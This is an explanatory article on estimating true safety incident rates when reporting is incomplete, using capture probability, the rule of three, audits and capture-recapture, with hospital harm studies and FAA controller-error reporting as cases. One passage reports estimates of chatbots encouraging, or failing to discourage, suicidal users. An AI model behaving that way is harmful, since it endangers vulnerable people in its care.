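# Measuring how safely a deployed system performs when incidents are under-reported

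## What an incident count can and cannot show

Hospitals, airlines, nuclear operators and, more recently, companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep records of what goes wrong in operation. Managers, regulators and buyers use these records to judge how safe a system is, usually by counting the entries. The count is easy to produce and understand, but it depends on both how often the system fails and how often failures are recorded. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because the count alone can't separate the two.

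Suppose an AI agent renews repeat prescriptions for a chain of pharmacies. In one year it handles a million sessions, and the incident log has twelve entries in which a patient received the wrong drug or the wrong dose. The log alone does not show whether the agent is very reliable and made only twelve mistakes, or made hundreds that mostly went unrecorded because the patients didn't notice, blamed the doctor, or complained to a pharmacist who wrote nothing down.

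### Terms

A safety-critical function is a task whose failure can kill, injure or cause other serious harm, such as renewing prescriptions or keeping aircraft apart. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or broke a safety limit. Organisations set that limit differently, so two incident counts are comparable only if their definitions match. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist spotted at the counter.

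Exposure is the amount of operation in which an incident could have happened, measured in units such as miles, flights, patient days or agent sessions. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate, which depends heavily on the unit chosen. For AI in hospitals, Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes three candidates: model outputs, documented decisions in which a clinician responded to an output, and patient encounters in which the system was active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. If a hospital had ten harmful events in a year with 5,000 encounters, 20,000 decisions and a million outputs, its rate would be one per 500 encounters, one per 2,000 decisions or one per 100,000 outputs.

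A safety claim states that a named system, in a named use, causes a named harm no more often than a stated rate. An example is "The agent supplies a wrong drug in no more than five of every million renewals", which someone could in principle show to be false. "The agent is safe" does not qualify because it leaves out the use, the harm and the rate. The stated rate often comes from a benchmark, which here means the rate against which people compare a system, such as the error rate of human pharmacists (in machine learning the word more often means a standard test). A safety case is the structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

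### The reporting chain

An incident is counted only if it gets through all six steps of the reporting chain. Suppose that the pharmacy agent causes 1,000 incidents, that the count comes from a public database, and that 70% of the incidents that reach each step get through it.

| Step | What has to happen | Incidents left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices that the tablets are wrong | 700 |
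| Attribution | That person traces the error to the agent and not to the doctor or the pharmacist | 490 |
| Recording | A member of staff writes it down | 343 |
| Disclosure | The company reports it to a regulator or publishes it | 240 |
| Capture by the database | The people who keep the database find the report and enter it | 168 |
| Fit with its scope | The event meets the database's definition of an incident | 118 |

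Multiplying 0.7 across the six steps gives 0.118, so the database contains about 12% of the incidents that happened. This percentage is the capture probability, the chance that an incident ends up in the record being counted. Each record of a system has its own capture probability. An incident reaches the company's own log after only the first three steps, so that log would hold 34% of the same incidents.

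Because the probabilities of passing each step multiply, repairing one step helps less than people tend to expect. If every incident passed the disclosure step, as under a strict and well-enforced reporting law, the capture probability would rise only from 12% to 17%. The capture probability also can't exceed the probability of passing the weakest step. If people notice a tenth of incidents, no later reporting rule can raise it above 10%. Detection failures are also the hardest to find afterwards because, unlike undisclosed incidents, they aren't in anyone's files.

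The 70% figure is only an illustration. In practice it varies widely between steps and between kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that public AI incident databases, which draw on the news, contain too many sudden and dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. A single capture probability is therefore an average, and a record that captures a tolerable share of incidents overall may still contain almost nothing about one kind of harm.

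### A model of the count

Write *r* for the true rate of incidents per unit of exposure, *T* for the exposure and *p* for the capture probability. Then

expected reports = *r* × *p* × *T*.

The model assumes that every entry in the record is a real incident. If staff sometimes blame the system for errors it did not make, these false entries can make the record overstate the harm.

If the exposure is known, dividing the incident count by it gives an estimate of *r* × *p*, but the count cannot be used to separate *r* from *p*. Twelve reports in a million sessions are equally consistent with a true rate of 12 per million and full capture, 100 per million and the 12% capture of the chain above, or 1,200 per million and 1% capture. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of *r* × *p* but leave *r* as uncertain as before.

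Trends in incident counts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a company improves its agent so that the true incident rate falls by 20%, and in the same year introduces a better reporting system that raises the share of incidents reported from 10% to 30%. If there were 1,000 incidents and 100 reports before, there are now 800 incidents and 240 reports, so the count has risen even though the system has become safer. The reverse case is more worrying. If the true rate doubles while the share reported drops from 30% to 10%, reports fall by a third. An organisation can produce this pattern by punishing people who report errors.

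Incident counts also depend on exposure, or how widely the systems are deployed. Santoro observes that when reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled.

Mengesha and colleagues worked through a case in which the amount of harm rose while the rate of harm fell. They estimated how many conversations between American users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm included the chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. No source gives that number, so they started from figures published by OpenAI. The company had stated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often successive models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues combined these figures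 with estimates of user numbers and assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They arrived at about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of two thirds. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which such a failure could occur grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

Those estimates rely heavily on extrapolation, and when the researchers simulated their own uncertainty, the reading "more exposure, lower rate" received a weight of only 59%. Still, the contrast with the reported incidents is striking. One public database had two matching cases for 2024, against an estimated 2.4 million. For 2025 the assessed count jumped to between 10,000 and 110,000, almost entirely because of two entries that summarised whole populations of conversations. Neither year's count is useful for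 measuring the rate, and the growth between them is even less useful.

The same researchers partly defend trends, because a constant bias cancels out when one period's count is divided by another's. If the same share of incidents was captured in both years, whether 10% or any other figure, the ratio of the two counts, corrected for exposure, equals the ratio of the true rates. Comparing two years is therefore safer than relying on either year's absolute figure, provided the capture probability stays constant. A new reporting law, a burst of press coverage or a better detection tool will change that probability, often in the very periods when people most want to know the trend.

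### When the count is zero

An empty record might seem to contain no information, but it does set an upper limit on the rate, provided that somebody knows the exposure and the capture probability. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of reports follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of no reports at all is *e*^(−*rpT*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has shrunk to 5%. Solving *e*^(−*rpT*) = 0.05 gives *rpT* = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, and so

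upper limit on *r* = 3 / (*pT*).

With full capture this reduces to 3/*T*, which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications, and credited it to the statistician Hanley. In their version, if none of *n* patients had the complication, the risk is at most 3/*n*, for *n* above 30. Smaller groups need an exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives from the binomial distribution. At 30 patients the exact limit is 9.5% and the rule of three gives 10%, so the rule is already a close approximation.

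If the pharmacy agent runs a million sessions without a reported incident, the upper limit on its incident rate is 3 per million, assuming every incident would have been logged. If only one in ten would have been logged, the limit is 30 per million. At the six-step chain's capture rate of 12%, it is about 25 per million. An owner who quotes the limit of 3 without evidence about the capture rate may be making a claim ten times stronger than the record supports, or more if fewer than one in ten incidents would have been logged.

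The same dependence appears in other fields. When a trial found no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were (*p*) and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long (*T*). *Missing data as data* gives the example of burglary. If 99% of a city's residents respond and none report a burglary, burglary there is at least rare, but much less follows if only 10% respond.

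After a million sessions with no recorded incidents, the upper limit of 3 per million is easy to misread as an estimate of the rate. A system with a true rate of one incident per million sessions and full capture has a 37% chance of recording no incidents in a million sessions, so an empty log is compatible with a rate well above zero and also with one far below 3 per million. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when they are treated as the rate in a later calculation or decision. It concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means using what is already known about the system and carrying the whole range of uncertainty forward.

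When a drug's side effect never appeared in the trials and came to light only through reports after the drug went on sale, regulatory guidance tells companies to state its frequency with the rule of three, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The guidance advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports, which is sensible because that rate is *r* × *p* and *p* is unknown. However, a side effect that none of 3,000 trial patients had is then listed as possibly affecting one in 1,000, even if it really affects one in a million.

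The bound also depends on assumptions that real systems break. One is that incidents are independent. If a single faulty update would cause ten wrong prescriptions in an afternoon, a million sessions without an incident limit the rate of such bursts to 3 per million sessions and the rate of incidents to 30 per million. Another assumption is that future sessions will resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is really its reliability in a particular environment, and that it can vary considerably from one user to another. If an agent has handled only simple renewals, its clean record doesn't show how safely it would handle complicated ones.

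A clean record is also evidence about a system only if the system stays the same. Every fix or update creates a slightly different product, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make things. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by that fix. Read strictly, this means that the period of failure-free operation has to start again at every release. Developers may have good reasons to think that an update changed nothing that matters, but those reasons are separate evidence that doesn't come from the clean record.

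The assumption about capture is the most troublesome, because the formula treats *p* as known when it is usually a guess. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, studied software tests in which some failures go unobserved. They found that the usual calculation is then too optimistic, and that testers cannot necessarily establish an arbitrarily low bound with arbitrarily high confidence without very strong assumptions about how failures are detected. For example, suppose there is a one in ten chance that the monitoring cannot detect the failure that matters. Such monitoring would produce a clean record whether or not the failure occurred, so only testing the monitoring itself, and not any number of clean sessions, can reduce that chance below one in ten.

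### Estimating what the record misses

#### An independent audit

The most direct way to estimate the capture probability is an independent audit, which looks for incidents, usually in a random sample of sessions, without waiting for reports. For the pharmacy agent, auditors could draw 10,000 of the year's million sessions at random and have pharmacists check each one against the original prescription. If they found four incidents, the estimate for the whole year would be 400. The log has twelve entries, so its capture probability would be about 3%.

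Quite different true rates could have produced a count of four by chance. The 95% range runs from about 110 to about 1,020 incidents in the year, so the log captured between 1% and 11% of them. The audit therefore gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but it does show that the log misses most incidents, about nine in ten even at the low end of the range.

The audit's estimate depends on sampling sessions at random. If the auditors had started from sessions with complaints, they would have found more incidents but learned nothing about the sessions in which nobody complained. Auditors also miss some incidents, which makes the audit's figure too low. A sample of practical size will usually contain no very rare incidents. At a true rate of 5 per million, 10,000 sessions would contain 0.05 incidents on average, so the auditors would almost certainly find none. They could then use the rule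 of three to conclude only that the rate is below 300 per million. Auditors can improve their chances of finding rare incidents without a larger sample by checking risky sessions more often and correcting the estimate for this afterwards.

#### Capture–recapture

When an audit is impossible, two separate records of the same incidents can sometimes be used to estimate the total. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a fresh catch is marked. Epidemiologists use the same method with lists of patients in place of catches, and *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) mentions applications to HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis.

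Suppose that pharmacists reported 60 incidents, that patients complained about 40, and that 20 events appear on both lists. Patients therefore complained about 20 of the 60 events that the pharmacists reported, or one third. If they complained about the same share of all incidents, the 40 complaints are one third of the total, and the total is 120. The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different events. That leaves 40 on neither list. In general the estimate, which carries the names of Lincoln and Petersen, is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap:

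*N* = (60 × 40) / 20 = 120.

A variant by Chapman, designed for small numbers, gives an estimate of 118, with a 95% range of roughly 90 to 146. The number of missing incidents could be anywhere from ten to more than sixty.

All this holds only if being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. *The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data* distinguishes two ways this condition can fail. The lists may be directly linked, as when a pharmacist who files a report also advises the patient to complain. Or the events may differ in how noticeable they are, so that conspicuous ones tend to appear on both lists and others on neither. In both examples, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance. Because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

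The error can be large. For example, a system might cause 100 conspicuous incidents and 100 quiet ones. If each list includes 80% of the conspicuous incidents and 20% of the quiet ones, and the lists are otherwise independent, each has 100 entries, 68 of them shared. The formula then gives 147 instead of 200. If the pharmacy agent caused 120 incidents that people could notice and another 500 that nobody could, the lists would still have 60 and 40 entries with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 120, and the lists would contain no evidence of the other 500.

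Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. This happens when two offices divide the work between them, so that an event handled by one seldom reaches the other and the overlap shrinks. Clerical errors have a similar effect. If the same incident appears under two descriptions and nobody matches them, the overlap looks too small. Two lists alone don't provide enough data to test for either problem, because estimating the total and the two capture probabilities uses all three available counts (events on the first list only, on the second only, and on both). A third list makes some forms of dependence detectable. Serious and obvious incidents tend to reach every list, so it is safer to treat a two-list estimate as a probable minimum.

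The problem largely disappears when one of the two lists comes from an audit of randomly chosen sessions. Incidents that even the auditors could not recognise remain a problem.

### The limit on very low failure rates

Some safety claims are so strong that even perfect records would not settle them. The best-known example is the civil aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure condition occur less than once in 10⁹ (a billion) hours of flight. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, counting only one of the many systems on board.

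They asked how much failure-free running it takes to believe in such a figure. Their answer uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion failure-free hours, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. Using the rule of three to set a 95% upper limit of one failure per billion hours would take three times as long.

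A prior opinion about a system's reliability helps only if it already comes close to supporting the conclusion. In one example, someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand has to start by more or less believing in the million. Past success with the same engineering method gives weaker support than it appears to. If a method has produced *n* good systems in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next system will be good is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes.

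NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long it would take to observe the first failure in a system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. The expected time is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel. Even then, an estimate based on a single failure would have a wide margin of error.

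Repairing faults as they appear can still leave an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli used published data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first few repairs. They found that even if this steep improvement continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so the remaining faults hardly ever cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

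IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding class. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also concedes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Aviation certifiers dropped numerical requirements for software errors and relied on good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. They were more sympathetic to designs that do not depend on a near-perfect program. For example, British nuclear guidance of the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate protection.

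Looking back at the argument after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what anyone can prove about software depends on the system, the claim, the confidence wanted in it and the evidence people can gather. They disagreed with people who had quoted the argument as if it set a fixed limit. Cheaper computing had already made very long simulated tests possible, and the doubt had moved to whether the test equipment could reliably recognise a wrong answer.

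The same shift happens in live use for software that runs in very many copies. An AI service that handles ten million sessions a day passes three billion in 300 days. With full capture and no incidents, the rule of three would put its incident rate below one in a billion sessions. With 10% capture, reaching the same limit takes 3,000 days, more than eight years, and the developer would have to leave the model unchanged throughout.

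## Hospitals: what record review finds that staff reports miss

The capture rates used so far were invented for illustration. Researchers have measured real ones for American hospitals by searching patients' records for harm and then checking which events other methods had picked up. These studies count adverse events, meaning harm that results from medical care. That includes an allergic reaction nobody could have foreseen, which is not an error, and excludes a dosing error that did not harm the patient.

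### How staff reports and record reviews work

A hospital incident report begins when a member of staff notices something wrong and fills in a form, on paper or on a computer, describing the event, its effect on the patient and, if known, its cause. Staff responsible for patient safety then decide whether to investigate. The fullest account of this process is *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services. All 189 hospitals in the study had a general incident reporting system, and 132 also had specialised ones, most often for tracking infections.

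HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, who said they expected staff to report any harm, but none of the hospitals kept a list of events staff had to report. A report therefore depends on someone recognising the harm, usually during ordinary work, deciding it should be reported, and finding time to write it down. Nurses wrote 31 of the 40 reports the study collected.

Record review starts from the patient's file instead. A full reading of every file by doctors takes too much labour for routine use, so the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit organisation, developed a shortcut in 2003 called the Global Trigger Tool. It works as follows:

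1. Reviewers, usually two or three nurses or pharmacists, take the files of patients who have already left hospital.
2. They look through the test results, drug orders, operation records and notes for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong. Examples are an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug, or the use of an antidote.
3. When they find a trigger, they read further to decide whether care harmed the patient and how badly.
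4. A doctor examines their findings and signs them off.

A trigger, such as a stopped drug, is only a reason to look more closely. A doctor may have stopped the drug because it caused bleeding or because the patient no longer needed it, and the reviewer has to find out which.

### Three methods on the same patients

The best-known comparison is *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater…* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011), which randomly sampled 795 adults who had stayed more than a day in one of three large American hospitals in October 2004. All three had well-established safety programmes, outside funding for safety research and electronic tools for detecting harm, so their reporting systems should have been among the better ones.

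The researchers counted any unintended physical injury that medical care had contributed to, if it required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or ended in death. They did not assess whether the injuries were preventable. They then compared trigger-based review with the hospitals' voluntary reports and with the Patient Safety Indicators, which are automated checks for signs of complications in discharge codes, the kind of data hospitals use for billing.

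The three methods together found 393 adverse events: 354 through record review, 35 through the indicators and 4 through staff reports. A third of admissions involved at least one event. Staff reports accounted for two of the 33 events in the three most severe grades and none of the eight deaths.

These counts add up exactly to the total (354 + 35 + 4 = 393), both overall and within each grade of severity. Read literally, this means that no event was found by more than one method and that record review missed all 39 events in the other two records, which is hard to believe. The capture–recapture formula in the previous section gives no estimate when the overlap is zero. Chapman's variant avoids the problem by adding one to each number. It gives (355 × 40) / 1 − 1 = 14,199 events, or about 18 for every patient in the sample.

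More probably, the tables count each event under a single method, even when two methods found it, and don't show which method was chosen. If shared events were counted under record review, the indicators found more than 35 events and staff reports more than 4. If they were counted under one of the other methods, record review found more than 354. A few of the 35 may also be false alarms, since the indicators sometimes flagged patients who had not been harmed. The "ten times" in the title is therefore a rough figure.

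A separate check at hospital A, one of the three, does not depend on how the tables treat overlap. A team led by doctors reviewed all the information the hospital held on the sampled patients, including health records from outside the stay in question. The researchers treated this review as the closest available approximation to the truth. In the table, sensitivity is the share of harmed patients that a method identified, and specificity is the share of unharmed patients that it correctly did not flag.

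| Method at hospital A | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri classification (a larger set of discharge codes) | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Staff reports | 0% | 100% |

Staff reports identified none of the harmed patients in the sample. The larger set of codes identified nearly half of them, but also flagged about one in ten unharmed patients. The first row also makes a true overlap of zero less plausible, because reviewers who identified 95% of the harmed patients are very unlikely to have missed every event that the codes detected.

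There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. The institute that developed the tool paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. The hospitals were specialist centres, which tend to treat more complicated cases. The definition of harm was also broad. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) cites two older record reviews that found harm in only 2.9% and 3.7% of hospital patients, compared with a third of admissions in this study. Classen and colleagues attribute that difference partly to their wider definition and partly to hospital patients having become sicker since the 1980s and early 1990s.

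### Harm stayed level while hospitals recorded more of it

HHS OIG has carried out two nationwide trigger-based reviews of patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people aged 65 and over. For the first, published in 2010, reviewers took a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008. Nurses screened the files with a modified Global Trigger Tool, and cases also went forward if the patient had returned to hospital within 30 days or if the billing data contained a diagnosis that was absent on admission. Doctors then examined 420 cases and identified 302 harm events, and 27% of the sampled patients had suffered at least one.

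The second study sampled 770 patients discharged in October 2018 and found that 25% had been harmed. About half of the harmed patients had an event that prolonged their stay, caused permanent harm, required life-saving treatment or contributed to death. The others had temporary harm that needed treatment. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points, so the fall from 27% to 25% is no evidence that care became safer.

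After each study, HHS OIG sent the hospitals a description of every event and asked whether their own systems had captured it. The results from the first study appeared in 2012, and those from the second appeared in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

| | Discharges in October 2008 | Discharges in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 27% | 25% |
| Harm events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
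| Events for which hospitals answered | 293 | 266 |
| Known to be captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 253 (86%) | about 130 (49%) |
| Unclear | no such category | about 42 (16%) |

The share of events captured in October 2018 could be anywhere between 35% and 51%. The upper figure assumes that every unclear event was captured, so the table doesn't establish a rise from 14% to 51%. The delay before HHS OIG sent its surveys may explain some of the uncertainty. The first survey went out about two years after the events, while Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* dates the second to 2023, five years after.

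The two studies also differ in what they counted as capture. The 2012 report is about incident reporting systems, and nurses reported most of its 40 captured events. The 2025 report counted any "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", and according to Fierce Healthcare the hospitals had found 54% of their captured events by reviewing medical records and 40% by monitoring patients in real time. The definitions overlap, because the earlier study also accepted documents such as infection logs, and HHS OIG later described the 14% as covering other internal surveillance systems. Still, much of the improvement could come from hospitals searching for harm themselves, so it doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report it.

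Captured events alone would have wrongly suggested that harm in these hospitals rose sharply between the two studies. Reviewers found 387 harm events per 1,000 patients in the first study and 388 in the second. Hospitals had captured 40 of every 293 events in the first, or about 53 per 1,000 patients, and at least 94 of every 266 in the second, or about 137 per 1,000. Recorded harm would have risen to 2.6 times its earlier level, or to almost four times if the unclear events were captured too. In the notation of the previous section, *r* stayed practically the same and *p* went up. Ten of the 34 administrators interviewed for the 2012 report had noticed this problem in their own data.

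Missed events can also distort comparisons between hospitals. In the 2025 study, teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events and other hospitals missed 46%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, possibly because teaching hospitals give more complex care. If both kinds of hospital harmed patients equally often, teaching hospitals would look safer in a ranking by recorded events.

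### Narrow definitions of harm

Hospitals explain the missing events more by what staff consider harm than by fear or laziness. In the 2012 study, administrators said that 62% of all the events were of a kind that staff would not have considered reportable. Often no mistake was visible, or the harm was an expected side effect, minor, or soon corrected. Some kinds of harm were so common that staff no longer regarded them as incidents. Another 25% of events were of a kind that staff normally reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them.

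HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported that last 25% as well, the share of events captured would have risen from 14% to only 38%. Reminders and simpler forms can help people who know that an event is reportable, but they do little for a nurse who sees a patient's bleeding as a normal risk of the medicine and believes there is nothing to report.

Reporting varied greatly by type of event. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, since falls are a familiar subject of safety training, but only one of 17 events related to catheters, a common source of infection. They reported two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported ones included four deaths from excessive bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs. A manager who set priorities from these reports would have focused on preventing falls and might hardly have noticed the problems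 with catheters. Several administrators worried that under-reporting could draw resources towards sudden, visible events and away from slower harm such as blood clots.

The explanations had changed little by the 2025 study. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease, which is a failure at the attribution step of the reporting chain. For 16%, capturing such events was not standard practice at the hospital (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%), and some hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death. Only 8% were events that the hospitals thought their systems should have caught, and 4% came to light after the patient had gone home.

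An event that staff call a known complication may still be preventable. Doctors who reviewed the October 2018 events judged that better care could have prevented 43% of them. They did not publish a separate figure for the events that staff had dismissed as complications, so the preventable share of those is uncertain.

Each hospital decides for itself which events are reportable, so the same event can be reportable in one hospital and not in another. This also makes it harder to pool data. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, which examines the bodies that collect and analyse reports from many hospitals, found that definitions varied so widely that it was hard to add up events or analyse national trends.

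### From the hospital's files to the regulator

Hospitals do not always investigate the events they capture or make changes in response. In the 2012 study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 captured events and changed a policy or practice after five. For the later set of 94, HHS OIG had enough information about 48. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of the investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring. The samples are small and the second is incomplete, but there is no evidence in them that hospitals that capture more events also investigate more of them. One possible reason is that a flag from software or a reviewer lacks the account of the circumstances that a nurse can give. This is why many administrators value staff reports for learning even when they distrust them as a measure.

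Hospitals report few events to outside authorities. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, compared the 94 captured events with the reporting rules of the states and of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals were required to report 15 of them and had reported five. Maxwell counted "don't know" answers as not reported, so the real number may be somewhat higher.

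Hospitals reported one of the eight events that they had to report to a state. Two of the seven unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. In one of these, the patient waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. Confusion over the rules probably explains some of the missing reports. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because its staff believed the patient had it on arrival, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days into the stay.

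Hospitals also voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 captured events. In total, outside bodies learned of 12 of the 266 harm events, or less than 5%, excluding confidential reports to patient safety organisations. Full compliance with the duty to report would have raised the number only to 22, because hospitals can't report events they haven't captured, and the rules don't require them to report most of those they have. Federal payment rules are no broader. One of the two CMS lists of hospital-acquired conditions covered 5% of the harm events that reviewers found, and the other covered 2%.

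### What record review costs and what it misses

The main obstacle to hospitals relying on record review is labour. Even with triggers to guide them, trained reviewers have to go through each file and a doctor has to check the results. National studies are also slow. HHS OIG published its harm rate for October 2018 in May 2022 and the capture rate for the same events three years later. Such studies find too few events per hospital to help any single one, since the 299 events were spread over 179 hospitals, fewer than two each on average.

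Rare events raise the sample size problem described in the previous section. Among the 780 patients in the first study, there were only five events from a widely used list of serious, largely preventable events. Hospital reporting systems had captured none of them. This shows a failure of reporting, but five events are far too few to tell whether such events are becoming more or less common.

Reviewers also have to use judgement, for example in deciding whether a patient's confusion came from a drug or from the illness. Sometimes, as with the bowel infection, they disagree with the hospital even about timing. The rules they follow can change the result considerably. In a study listed by HHS OIG, Kennerly and colleagues (2014) reviewed 9,017 hospital stays and found harm in 21% of admissions when they excluded events already present on arrival and in 33% when they included them. Harm rates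 from record review, like incident counts, are therefore comparable only if they were produced under the same rules.

Finally, reviewers can find only harm that left a trace in the file. Classen and colleagues treat their own figures as a minimum, and note that researchers who watch care as it happens consistently find more adverse events than those who review records afterwards. The team that did the check at hospital A also worked from documents, so the tool's 94.9% sensitivity is the share of documented harm that it found. If some harm went unrecorded, the tool found a smaller share of the total.

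Software could reduce the cost and delay of record review. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, proposed a state pilot of automated monitoring that searches electronic records for harm in near real time. This would make it practical to check every patient's record instead of a sample, although it would still miss harm that nobody documents.

For now, most hospitals rely on their own systems to capture harm, and outsiders seldom test how much those systems capture. The private bodies that accredit most American hospitals told HHS OIG, for its 2012 report, that they review how a hospital uses its information about events. They said they would examine how the hospital collects that information only if they saw signs of a problem, but a reporting system that misses most harm may not produce any.

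In its 2025 report, HHS OIG asked CMS and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to agree on common definitions of harm. It also asked CMS to have inspectors prioritize the rule that hospitals must track harm, and to have its quality improvement contractors help hospitals find weaknesses in their reporting. As of August 2026, the agencies had carried out none of these recommendations. HHS OIG had closed the one on inspections as unimplemented in November 2025, after CMS neither accepted nor rejected it. The others remained open, with updates due from CMS on 8 October 2026 and from AHRQ in February 2027.

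## Air traffic control: from self-reported errors to automatic detection

Hospital reviewers find missed harm by going back through patients' files. Air traffic control has a better source, because radar records the positions of aircraft whether or not anyone thinks something went wrong. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both runs the service and counts its errors. For years it relied largely on controllers and their managers to report errors, and later added software that searches the radar data for them.

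### How the FAA recorded controllers' errors

A controller's main task is to keep aircraft at least a set distance apart. In the approach facilities that guide aircraft to and from airports, the usual minimum is 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft lose separation when they are closer than both minimums. The FAA called this an operational error if a controller had caused it and less than 90% of the required distance remained, which for two aircraft at the same height meant less than 2.7 miles. If a pilot had broken a rule, the FAA counted the event separately, as a pilot deviation.

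The centres that guide aircraft at high altitude had long had software to detect such errors, but nearly 300 towers and approach facilities depended entirely on controllers to report their own. After a report, a manager replayed the radar and voice recordings and decided whether there had been an error and who had made it. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation had criticised this reliance on self-reporting for years, and returned to it in *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013).

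### Misclassified errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

Whistleblowers twice led the inspector general to investigate the approach facility (TRACON) at Dallas–Fort Worth, one of the world's busiest airports. Mead (2005) reported on the first investigation in *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*. For seven years, supervisors had taken controllers' word on whether they had made an error, although FAA rules required a formal investigation using the recordings. The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections.

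Managers then began to replay the recordings, but they often misclassified the events. Scovel (2008), in a second report with the same title, listed 62 misclassified events between November 2005 and July 2007. Of these, 52 were operational errors and 10 were operational deviations, in which an aircraft enters another controller's airspace without proper coordination. Managers had blamed pilots for 39 and closed the other 23 as "non-events". Fifteen of the 52 errors were in the two most serious severity categories.

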